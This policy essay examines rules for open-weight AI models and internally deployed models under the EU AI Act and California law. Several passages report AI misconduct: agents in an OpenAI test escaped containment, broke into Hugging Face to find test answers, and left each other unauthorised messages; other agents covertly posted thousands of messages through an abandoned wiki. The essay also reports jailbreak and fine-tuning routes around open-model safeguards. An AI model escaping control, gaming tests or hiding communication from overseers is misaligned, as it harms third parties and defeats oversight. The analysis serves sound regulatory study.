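Few people dispute that published weights are impossible to recall, but that permanence is also one of the reasons people want them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that open models give users a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue. A hospital that builds its records software on a rented model depends on one company's prices and decisions, and perhaps on a foreign government's decisions too. If heavy duties stopped everyone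 from publishing weights, a few firms would decide who could use the technology and on what terms.

This worry about concentrated power is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a delay. The hospital could probably manage with an open model that was six months older, and so could a researcher in Nairobi who adapts a model to Swahili. But both would fall behind competitors who could afford the newest closed models.

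The premise about safeguards is also well supported. Someone who downloads a model can leave out the developer's filters, and Tse and colleagues report that a small amount of further training can often undo the model's refusals. Only one person needs the skill to retrain the model, because that person can publish the altered version for everyone.

Users can bypass the safeguards of some open-weight models with little alteration to the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic, which develops Claude and competes with Z.AI, published the work, so the comparison deserves some caution. But AISI, which sells no models, also found that safeguards barely hindered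 its tests of two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### What counts as added risk

The main counterargument about safeguards is that removing them matters only if the model then offers something people could not already get. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools make possible. The idea shaped the debate in 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues argued that studies of open models had rarely measured it, and a US government report found too little evidence to justify restrictions. Open models were weaker then, and comparing them with a search engine was often fair.

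The answer now depends heavily on the baseline used to measure a model's marginal risk. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI matched one of Anthropic's closed models in three simulated networks built to test attacks. If the baseline is all existing models, Kimi K3.1 Pro added nothing new in those tests. But a criminal cannot use Claude Mythos 5 freely, because Anthropic can filter its answers and close accounts. Kimi was the first model that anyone can download to reach that level. The better baseline is what a malicious person could use in practice, and by that measure Kimi's marginal risk was substantial.

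Small increases also add up. Suppose ten open models come out in succession, and each raises the expected damage from cybercrime by 5% over the one before. Each developer could honestly call its contribution small. Together they would raise the damage by:

1.05^10 − 1 ≈ 63%

Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to check periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release. A single developer has little reason to do that, since its competitors caused most of the increase. A regulator could do it better, by comparing each new model with a baseline fixed at the start of the year.

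Even so, marginal risk is useful for deciding how much scrutiny a model needs. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive testing, with outside audits, for open models that exceed the closed frontier, standard tests for those that match it, and lighter checks for those well below it. This would spare most open developers the most intensive testing. But as the frontier rises, being well below it could become a poor guide to safety, for the same reason that a place in a ranking is a poor basis for the EU's top tier.

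### Lost monitoring and the value to defenders

When Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for spying in 2025, Anthropic could see the accounts and ban them. If the hackers had run downloaded weights instead, the developer would have had no record of their activity. Ordinary faults are also harder to fix in open models, because every product built on a popular model may share its flaws, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it.

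Monitoring of closed models is much better than no monitoring, but it can fail. OpenAI's first known record of the Medicare breach came nearly eight weeks after the breach happened.

The other reply is that openness helps people defend against attacks and study models. They can run an open model on their own computers without sending sensitive data to another company, and adapt it to the systems they protect. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

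Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, and Delangue is probably right about companies with good security engineers. Open models mainly benefit defenders with the staff to use them, while the harm may fall on organisations without such staff. This is a reason to combine the publication of models with help for weaker defenders. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy statement from the American developer Thinking Machines, also supports this approach.

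Researchers have a stronger case for access to the weights. Some safety research involves examining a model's internal calculations, which an interface does not reveal, and AISI says its transparency team needs weights for some of its work. A developer could give weights only to approved researchers, but it would then be choosing who can scrutinize its model this closely.

### Whether open models are dangerous yet

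The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by Irregular, a security research firm. This was the firm's best result for an open model. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the same model turned security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

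These are tests, and real attacks require more than a capable model. Before Z.AI published GLM-5.3, many people had warned that open models this capable could cause a disaster. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that no such disaster had happened and that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic's similarly capable Claude Mythos Preview had leaked in April. A wave of critical software vulnerabilities then became public in what some people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" might not be the right word for an expensive and turbulent period.

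Lambert's distinction between faster growth in attacks and a sudden collapse is useful because researchers could test it. They could count serious incidents, identify the models attackers used where possible, and compare the trend before and after each major open release. They would have to interpret Black October carefully, because defenders also use AI to find vulnerabilities and a disclosed flaw is not an attack. So far, the evidence supports extra duties for open models with strong cyber capabilities better than it supports predictions of disaster.

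There are fewer public incidents involving biological weapons, and it would be reckless to wait for more. Regulators will have to act on tests and expert judgement, and decide how much uncertain risk to accept.

### The gap between open and closed models

Open models have stayed a few months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

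Kimi's gap had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By this measure, the gap grows by one day each day until someone publishes a better open model, so any figure depends partly on when it is measured. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for the first part of 2026. Developers may also reach a given score privately long before they release a model.

How far open models appear to lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely explanation is that some developers train, deliberately or accidentally, on material close to the public tests. Scores on private tests are therefore probably a better guide to how much time regulators have.

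*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis by Barry, found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity in October. In July, AISI put the gap at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months in 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where an attack took 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours, its closest match was a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it tested fewer networks than short tasks, and those networks had no active defenders.

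AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its result whether open models would match the large jump closed models had made that spring. In December it found that the gap had broadly held. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so Kimi took about five months to catch up, although neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

### What a delay would buy

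AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. A law could lengthen that time by making developers wait before they publish weights.

Suppose every country required developers to wait six months after first offering a model through an interface before publishing its weights. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot offered the model to customers on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights. Under the rule, the weights would come out on 23 April 2027, 170 days later than they did. Kimi would be 234 days behind at release, or nearly eight months, instead of 64 days. If other open developers also publish soon after launch, the gap in cybersecurity would grow from six or seven months to about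 a year.

If only the United States adopted the rule, Amazon would have to hold back Ergo, which scores 323, while everyone could still download Kimi, which scores 337. Attackers would lose nothing unless Ergo was unusually good at some dangerous task, but American firms that distrust Chinese models would lose their best domestic alternative. A European rule would have a similar weakness, since Moonshot could exclude the European Union in Kimi's licence and criminals there would download the weights anyway.

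This is the most serious practical objection to strict national rules on open release, but it does not apply equally to every duty. Requiring Amazon to test Ergo before release does the public very little harm even if Moonshot does nothing similar, but requiring it to withhold a model that adds no danger does more harm and achieves almost nothing. A delay should therefore apply only to a model that clearly exceeds the best downloadable one in a dangerous ability, and the countries where such models come from need to agree on it. The United States has not yet settled its own position. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing certain advanced models does not so far cover open ones.

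The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it and they install the update. The Firefox result suggests that attackers can now exploit even the short period between the fix and the update. Faster updates might protect ordinary users as much as an extra month of delay. A six-month delay would help less against biological weapons, because developing a treatment and distributing it to millions of people usually takes longer.

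### Safeguards meant to survive modification

The case for stricter duties on open-weight models would be weaker if their safeguards were hard to remove. Most safeguards are not hard to remove, because developers add them after the model has learned the dangerous material. Researchers are therefore trying to prevent models from learning that material in the first place.

The simplest approach is to filter the training data. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites a study in which filtering made a 6.9-billion-parameter model ten times as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a useful document may contain only a few unwanted lines. In their tests on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced the unwanted ability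 more in the larger models.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to suppress knowledge as well as filter it out of the training data. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous material and removed medical text from the training data. Between ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they added steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At one billion parameters, retraining the model to the level of an unfiltered one then took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

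Whether requiring 20 times as much training is enough of a deterrent depends on who is trying to restore the dangerous ability. If restoring it to a filtered 8-billion-parameter model takes a billion tokens of training, the usual rule of thumb gives about 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP. That is 27 hours on one H100 chip at half its peak speed, or about $80 at $3 an hour. Multiplying the training by 20 raises the cost to roughly $1,600, which would discourage a curious teenager but not a ransomware gang. Either would also need 20 times as much suitable text, which could be the greater obstacle for rare subjects.

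*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models (2026)* questions whether filtering the training data is what makes filtered models resist tampering. Two models can give identical answers but respond very differently to further training because their parameters are arranged differently. The researchers rearranged an unfiltered model's parameters and, with few resources, made it about as resistant as the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once the arrangement of parameters is taken into account. If they are right, slow relearning does not prove that the knowledge is absent, and a regulator should not accept "we filtered the data" as proof that a safeguard will last.

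Comparing methods is difficult because researchers have often chosen their own attacks and measures. To make results comparable, *TamperBench* (2026) applies the same nine attacks to 21 open-weight models. Models for biology need separate tests. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open left data on many viruses out of training, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody had established how well this resists tampering. Its experiments train protein models of several sizes on filtered data and measure the compute needed to restore the missing capabilities.

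Even durable filtering would leave gaps. Tse and colleagues note that someone can supply the missing information while the model is running, for example by connecting it to a collection of documents. Filtering also seems better suited to biological threats than to cyberattacks. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general model, but skill at finding software flaws is hard to separate from skill at writing software. One billion parameters is also only about a thousandth the size of the largest open models. Filtering is worth requiring where the dangerous knowledge is specific enough to remove, but nobody has yet shown that it makes a frontier model safe to publish.

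### Five ways to set the duties

The main proposals differ in who has to act and when:

| Proposal | What it would require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal duties | The same tests, risk limits and incident reports as for a closed model | Some duties assume control that the developer has given up |
| Duties only before release | Tests that include hostile modification, and safeguards built in during training | Nobody has to act on problems found later |
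| Staged release | An interface first, then approved users, then public weights | The last stage is still irreversible |
| Duties on platforms | Checks on uploaded models or on customers who rent computers | People can share copies elsewhere or run them privately |
| Better documentation | A record of the model's origins, tests and known failures | It does not stop anyone who intends harm |

The AI Act imposes the same duties on open-weight and closed models that pose systemic risk. Fairness could mean requiring the same tasks of all developers or holding their models to the same limit on risk. If a closed model turns out to pose a new danger, its developer can filter its answers or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this to copies that others have downloaded, so enforcing the requirement would effectively ban open-weight release, while excusing the developer would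 effectively create an exemption.

An equal limit on risk works better, and it makes the test for open release stricter. Suppose testers retrain the model that scored 45, as attackers with the weights would, and raise its score to 54, above the 50 at which the developer's second cyberattack tier began. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and prevents such retraining, it can reasonably use 45 plus its safety margin, but if it publishes the weights, the model belongs in the second tier. Tse and colleagues also conclude that an open model should cross a risk threshold at a lower level of tested capability, because others can modify it and the developer cannot control where they use it.

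Open developers cannot control copies of their models after release, so testing beforehand is their most important duty. They can still warn users about flaws discovered later, publish corrected versions, look for dangerous variants on public websites and report what they find to the authorities. These duties cost little and do not require control over anyone's copy. Requiring a developer to monitor every use would be pointless, and the law should explicitly exclude that duty.

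Staged release could give defenders some of the time to prepare that a fixed delay would, without treating every model alike. The report *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers that let developers release more only as they demonstrate safety. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones: full release for broadly acceptable risk, restricted or gradual release for tolerable risk, and no release for unacceptable risk.

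Their example of staged release is GLM-5.3, which Z.AI gave first to approved security partners, then to customers through an interface, and only later to everyone. The stages may have given defenders time, but they did not make the published model hard to misuse, since Fasano and colleagues defeated its safeguards in most of their tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for download 12 days after it was released through an interface, which was too little time for most organisations even to schedule a software update. A stage is useful only if something that happens during it can postpone the next one, such as an outside evaluator finding a serious danger or the makers of critical software needing longer to fix flaws.

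Platforms could enforce some rules after publication. Hugging Face, GitHub and the Chinese site ModelScope host most of the popular models, so they could remove versions advertised as having no safeguards, or ask for identification before people download the most dangerous ones. This would stop some casual misuse. But Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy. Determined users could also exchange files directly.

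Companies that rent out computers may have more influence than those that store model files. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes 13 chips, which most people would have to rent. The rental company could then watch for signs of attacks, as it can for closed models, though its customers would lose some of the privacy that drew them to open weights. This advantage does not last. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match the frontier within about a year, according to its *Open-weight models* page. Duties on rental companies would therefore help most in the first months after a release, which is also when defenders most need the time.

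Documentation is the least controversial proposal, but in practice it is far from adequate. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, the page that describes a model to its users, but only 376 included fields specifically about safety and 106 came with a policy on acceptable use. Popular models were no better documented than others. Many cards warned that a model might produce harmful content without explaining how anyone had tested it or when it failed. The study relied partly on counting safety-related words, so its figures may overstate how much useful information the cards contain.

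They propose a standard safety card with three main parts: which earlier models and synthetic data shaped the model, how its developer trained it to behave, and how it performed in realistic safety tests. Before choosing a model, the Lyon start-up could use the card to check whether the developer had tested how the model treats job applicants. The card might also reveal that a small model had learned from a much larger one, which its training compute does not show.

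Chae and colleagues would also attach use policies to licences written for AI models. Standard open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 give everyone broad rights with almost no conditions, so a separate policy that forbids certain uses may conflict with the licence and have no legal force. In Europe, a provider that adopts a new licence with many restrictions could lose its exemption, although the Commission's guidelines leave some room for proportionate limits on uses that threaten safety or fundamental rights. A clear licence would give a developer grounds to sue a company that used its model unlawfully, but it would have little effect on a criminal the developer could not find.

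The safety card is the better idea, and the EU's open-source exemption is a convenient way to encourage it. To qualify for the exemption, a provider already has to publish information on how to use its model. The Commission could specify that this information includes the model's origins, safety tests and known failures. Small developers would still not have to write the longer documents for the authorities, and firms that build on their models would get much of the information that exempt providers can now leave out.

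## Whether rules reach models used only inside a company

Internal deployment is the use of a model only inside the company that developed it. Most of the AI Act's duties for models begin when a provider places a model on the market, so a company might use one internally for months, or permanently, without triggering them.

Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it publicly, and cites METR's estimate that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal models have privileged access and do high-stakes work, but face none of the public scrutiny that often pushes companies to fix their products.

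### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had reduced their usual safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an "internal-only research model" had the "broadest confirmed role", according to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). OpenAI had never intended to release that model.

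The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents going online and leaving each other messages without permission, but the leaders who handle a related outage in July do not know how significant this is |
| 11–12 July | Agents spread through Hugging Face's systems |
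| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack to the public |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it when it warned the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It found out five days later.

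OpenAI also told the AI Office about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones. Küsters's analysis for the think tank cep, *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that it probably fell outside the reporting rules, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and if it was already on the EU market, OpenAI had reporting duties for it regardless of the research model's status. If the research model had acted alone, the duty to report would have depended on whether the Act covers a model that nobody outside the company can use.

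### What the AI Act's wording covers

The strongest argument that the Act does not cover a model used only inside a company begins with Article 2, which sets the Act's scope. The Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and putting into service includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. For general-purpose AI models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. That requires supplying the model commercially to the Union market, for distribution or use, and a company that gives a model to its own engineers has not supplied it to a market in the ordinary sense.

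The exceptions for research strengthen this argument. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. A developer could therefore argue that its duties never begin for a model it never releases. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, describes this as a structural gap in a law written for finished models.

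The European Commission's guidelines treat some internal use as placing a model on the market. Their examples include using a model for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. This example mirrors recital 97 in the Act's preamble, which says that the duties for models should "in any case not apply" to purely internal processes that are not essential to serving others and do not affect people's rights. An unreleased model that a developer used to decide which customers' accounts to close would probably be covered, even if no customer ever used it.

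The duties on systemic risk apply throughout a model's lifecycle, including pre-training. A developer that plans to sell a model with systemic risk therefore can't leave its safety work until launch, and may have to notify the Commission before training ends. But these duties apply only to providers, and the lifecycle rule doesn't settle whether a developer that never plans to sell its model counts as one.

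The same rule might still have applied to OpenAI's research model. If OpenAI made the research model by further training the base of a product it already sold in Europe, the two would count as one model with one set of duties. They would be separate models if the research model had its own pre-training run. OpenAI describes it as "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol", which fits either possibility.

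### The argument from internal products

Andrš argues that companies cannot assume the Act exempts models they use only internally. Pistillo calls the matter an open question, but finds that the most persuasive argument for coverage rests on the difference between a model and a system. To do useful work inside a company, a model needs an interface, tools and permissions, which make it part of an AI system. The company puts that system into service when it supplies it for its own use in the Union. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service should be considered to have placed the model on the market too.

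By this reasoning, if a Californian developer gave its engineers in Dublin an internal coding agent, the Act would cover the underlying model. If only engineers in San Francisco used the agent, the argument would be much weaker, because the system would not be in use in the Union. Pistillo notes that the Act can also apply to a system abroad if its output is used in the Union, for example when the San Francisco office sends an agent's research results to Dublin.

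Pistillo also considers a simpler argument, that using a model in one's own business is already a commercial use on the market. But this stretches the natural meaning of "placing on the market" and would remove most of the difference between that phrase and "putting into service". A better supporting argument is that, under the strict reading, the Act could oddly cover an internal system built on a narrow, weaker model while leaving out the general-purpose models that worry regulators most.

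The route through internal systems relies heavily on recital 97. As Pistillo points out about a different recital, a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. A developer could argue that recital 97 therefore cannot extend the Act to the internal use of models, since Article 2 mentions such use only for systems. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, calls the recital's rule a "rather hidden but significant legal fiction" and observes that the guidelines quote it without explaining its limits.

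The words "in any case" in the recital suggest that the exemption for purely internal, non-essential processes applies even when the company has built its model into a system. Pistillo's route therefore probably works only when the model's use is essential to customers or affects people's rights, and the Commission's example already covers those situations.

Neither helps much with the Hugging Face test. OpenAI was testing the research model rather than using it to run the business, and Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes into service. Küsters is probably right about that model, unless it came from the same pre-training run as a released model.

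### What California requires

California's SB 53 largely avoids the problem because it defines a frontier model by training compute, not by whether it has been released. A large developer's safety framework must explain how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. The AI Act has no equivalent that clearly applies to a model its developer never releases.

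California's rules on incidents are much narrower. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the four kinds of incident that developers must report under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit the deception and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

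They conclude that the Hugging Face intrusion arguably met none of the four. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on another company, so the condition about the test's purpose may be satisfied. Deception is harder to show. According to Küsters, OpenAI's staff told a security conference in August that concealment had not been the main problem, and some agents had apparently recognised in their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot", which might help a regulator argue that it revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. But the regulator would have to prove that all the conditions were met before it could get the report, which is meant to supply that kind of evidence.

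A bill in Congress has the same weakness. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, and its sponsors named the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's reporting duty excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which seems to leave out the incident. The draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack.

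SB 53 also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, so a developer's quarterly summary could be accurate and still omit a break-in at another company. Arnold and Llerena warn that when reports depend on risk assessments without minimum standards, companies have a reason to do fewer or less rigorous assessments. They also criticise some state laws for limiting what officials can share from assessments of internal use.

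### A coder and a trainer

Suppose a company has a model that it will never release and uses only to write its own code. If the model writes small scripts for the finance department, its work is internal and no customer depends on it, so the Commission would probably not apply the rules to the model. If it writes and repairs nearly all the software behind the company's chatbot, its work looks essential to a service for others.

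Most real cases will fall between these two. A model might write 40% of the chatbot's code, and human engineers might be able to replace it within six months at great expense. The guidelines do not specify whether "essential" means the service would stop without the model or only get worse. The first meaning would exempt almost any company that kept enough engineers, so the second seems more useful. But a court could prefer the first because it is closer to the word's ordinary meaning.

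A company might use a model only to help train its successor, by designing experiments, writing training tasks and scoring the results. Flaws in the model can then spread to the successor, which the company intends to sell. For example, a model that has learned to cheat on tests may reward cheating in the next one. The Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk.

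Pistillo argues that the EU AI Act's research exceptions would usually not cover a model used only inside a company. Article 2(8) exempts research on a model before it goes into service, but not research the model later carries out. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used only for scientific research, which the preamble contrasts with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo draws that distinction by analogy with EU chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and as product research if it aims to develop a product or scale up its production. A small model built to study how deception arises would then count as scientific, but a model that improves the training of next year's product would not. Pistillo accepts that the line is blurred, because a general discovery may end up in a product and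 some pure science, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider, is done on a very large scale.

But the developer still has a good argument that a model used only to train its successor is exempt. The exception in the definition of a general-purpose AI model covers "research, development or prototyping" and is not limited to science. Recital 97 applies it to models used solely for those purposes before they go on the market. A model that only trains its successor fits that description well, and until the successor goes on sale, there is no product that its work could be essential to.

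This table compares the rules for a large developer whose staff use the model in both California and Europe:

| The model's only use | AI Act, strict reading | AI Act, Pistillo's reading | SB 53's internal-use duties, above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking safety tests before any other use | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear whether a test counts as internal use |
| Writing code that customers' service depends on | Not covered, though the Commission disagrees | Covered | Covered |
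| Training its successor | Not covered | Covered if the work is product-oriented | Covered |
| Purely scientific experiments | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Under the Commission's example, then, the model that maintains a chatbot is more likely to be covered than the one that shapes the next generation of models. From a safety point of view, it should be the reverse. The AI Office may learn something about the second model when its successor reaches the market, but by then the training that needed scrutiny is over. The information would come from the Model Report, which must outline how the developer plans to improve a model over the next six months, including with other AI models.

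AI developers already use their models to help build other models. Pistillo cites Anthropic's statement that it uses existing Claude models to help develop future ones. Google DeepMind has reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, made training those models more efficient. OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If developers come close to such goals, an exception for research could cover much of what their most capable models do.

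### Whether duties should start earlier

Developers reasonably worry that reports could reveal trade secrets to competitors or foreign intelligence services, such as the fact that an unreleased model has made a company's research twice as fast. But regulators in other industries handle valuable secrets, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cites the US drug regulator's rule on protecting them. A report could also leave out how the company trained the model and focus on what the model can do, which systems it can reach and what has gone wrong. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. They also suggest sharing information confidentially with other parts of government and with allies, though confidentiality gets harder to maintain with every new recipient.

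Voluntary disclosure would protect secrets better, but companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. Companies may also miss problems. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a separate case in which OpenAI's agents spent two months passing messages through an abandoned website, making about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI's leadership knew for weeks before the company said anything publicly.

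The burden on research is a stronger objection to detailed duties than to basic ones. OpenAI was training several research models in May and June, and a full Model Report for each would have taken time from other work, including safety work. A compute threshold would exclude most small experiments, and one periodic report could cover all the larger models. Arnold and Llerena note METR's argument that periodic reports also remove the incentive to rush an assessment just before a launch. Küsters compares AI testing with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones. A similar rule for AI would require little of a developer unless something went wrong.

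It is harder to say when the duties should start. A model changes throughout training, and staff may begin using it before it is finished. Pistillo quotes Anthropic as saying it gave staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training. Duties that began when staff first used a model would have come too late for OpenAI's research model, because agents had already sent each other unauthorised messages during its training runs.

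The duties could start at different times. Rules could require a developer to contain and monitor a model from the start of a large training run, because the model may first try to escape then. They could require the developer to assess the wider risks before giving the model broad access to company systems or letting it lead research. The duty to report a break-in at another organisation should apply at any stage, since the victim's loss is the same whether or not the model was for sale.

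Küsters wants the Commission to use the Code or new guidance to clarify how developers should report serious incidents during testing before release. That would help companies willing to cooperate, but guidance cannot extend the Act's scope. If the Court of Justice adopted the strict reading of Article 2, only an amendment could extend the rules to a model like OpenAI's.

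## Who checks compliance, and whether release needs permission

The AI Office learned about the Hugging Face intrusion from OpenAI, the company whose models carried it out. Regulators usually depend on developers for such information. According to Uuk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories of a recent open letter to EU leaders complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, such as those about training compute and test results.

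### Four ways to check a developer

Under self-assessment with disclosure, the developer tests its own model, decides whether to release it, and reports its reasons to a regulator or the public. In an outside audit, another organisation tests the model or examines the developer's claims. In testing by a regulator, public officials or experts they appoint run their own tests. Under licensing, releasing a model is illegal until an authority approves it.

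The model that scored 45 on its developer's cyberattack test fell below the second tier, which began at 50. Under self-assessment, the developer chooses the safety margin and may decide that 45 is low enough. An auditor with better tools might get a score of 52 from the same model and publish the result, but the developer could release it anyway. A regulator that got 52 could order the developer to hold the model back, if the law gave it that power. Under a licensing system, the model could not go on sale until the authority was satisfied, so no order would be needed.

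When the authority is slow or short of staff, a licensing requirement delays the release of even harmless models, but without one, developers can release models before the authority has checked them.

| Arrangement | Access | Expertise | Main threat to independence | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment with disclosure | The developer has it already | The developer's own staff | The developer profits from release | The developer |
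| Outside audit | By agreement, unless a law requires it | Specialist evaluators | Fees, job offers and the hope of another invitation | The developer, unless a law makes the audit binding |
| Testing by a regulator | By legal demand or voluntary agreement | Officials and experts they appoint | Political pressure, reliance on the developer for information | The regulator, if it can issue orders |
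| Licence before release | As a condition of applying | Officials and experts they appoint | Political pressure, lobbying by applicants and their rivals | The regulator, by withholding approval |

The EU combines the first three. A developer that follows the Code of Practice assesses its own model, usually brings in outside evaluators, and may face tests by the AI Office, but it does not need the office's approval to release the model. China's rules come closer to a licence, because a service offered to the public that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm.

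### What the AI Office can do

The AI Act gives the Commission powers over model providers, and the AI Office exercises them. The Office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For this it can require access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It can then tell the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

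Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release and that refusing an information request is itself punishable. But a developer does not have to delay release while the Commission decides whether to evaluate a model.

Fines are capped at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for firms with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If it put the chance of paying that much at one in five, the expected fine would be €120 million. If delaying its new model by three months would cost €300 million, the threat of a fine alone would not make it wait. The power to take a model off the European market is probably a stronger deterrent, because the company would lose sales for as long as the restriction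 lasted.

### From the first letters to a possible case

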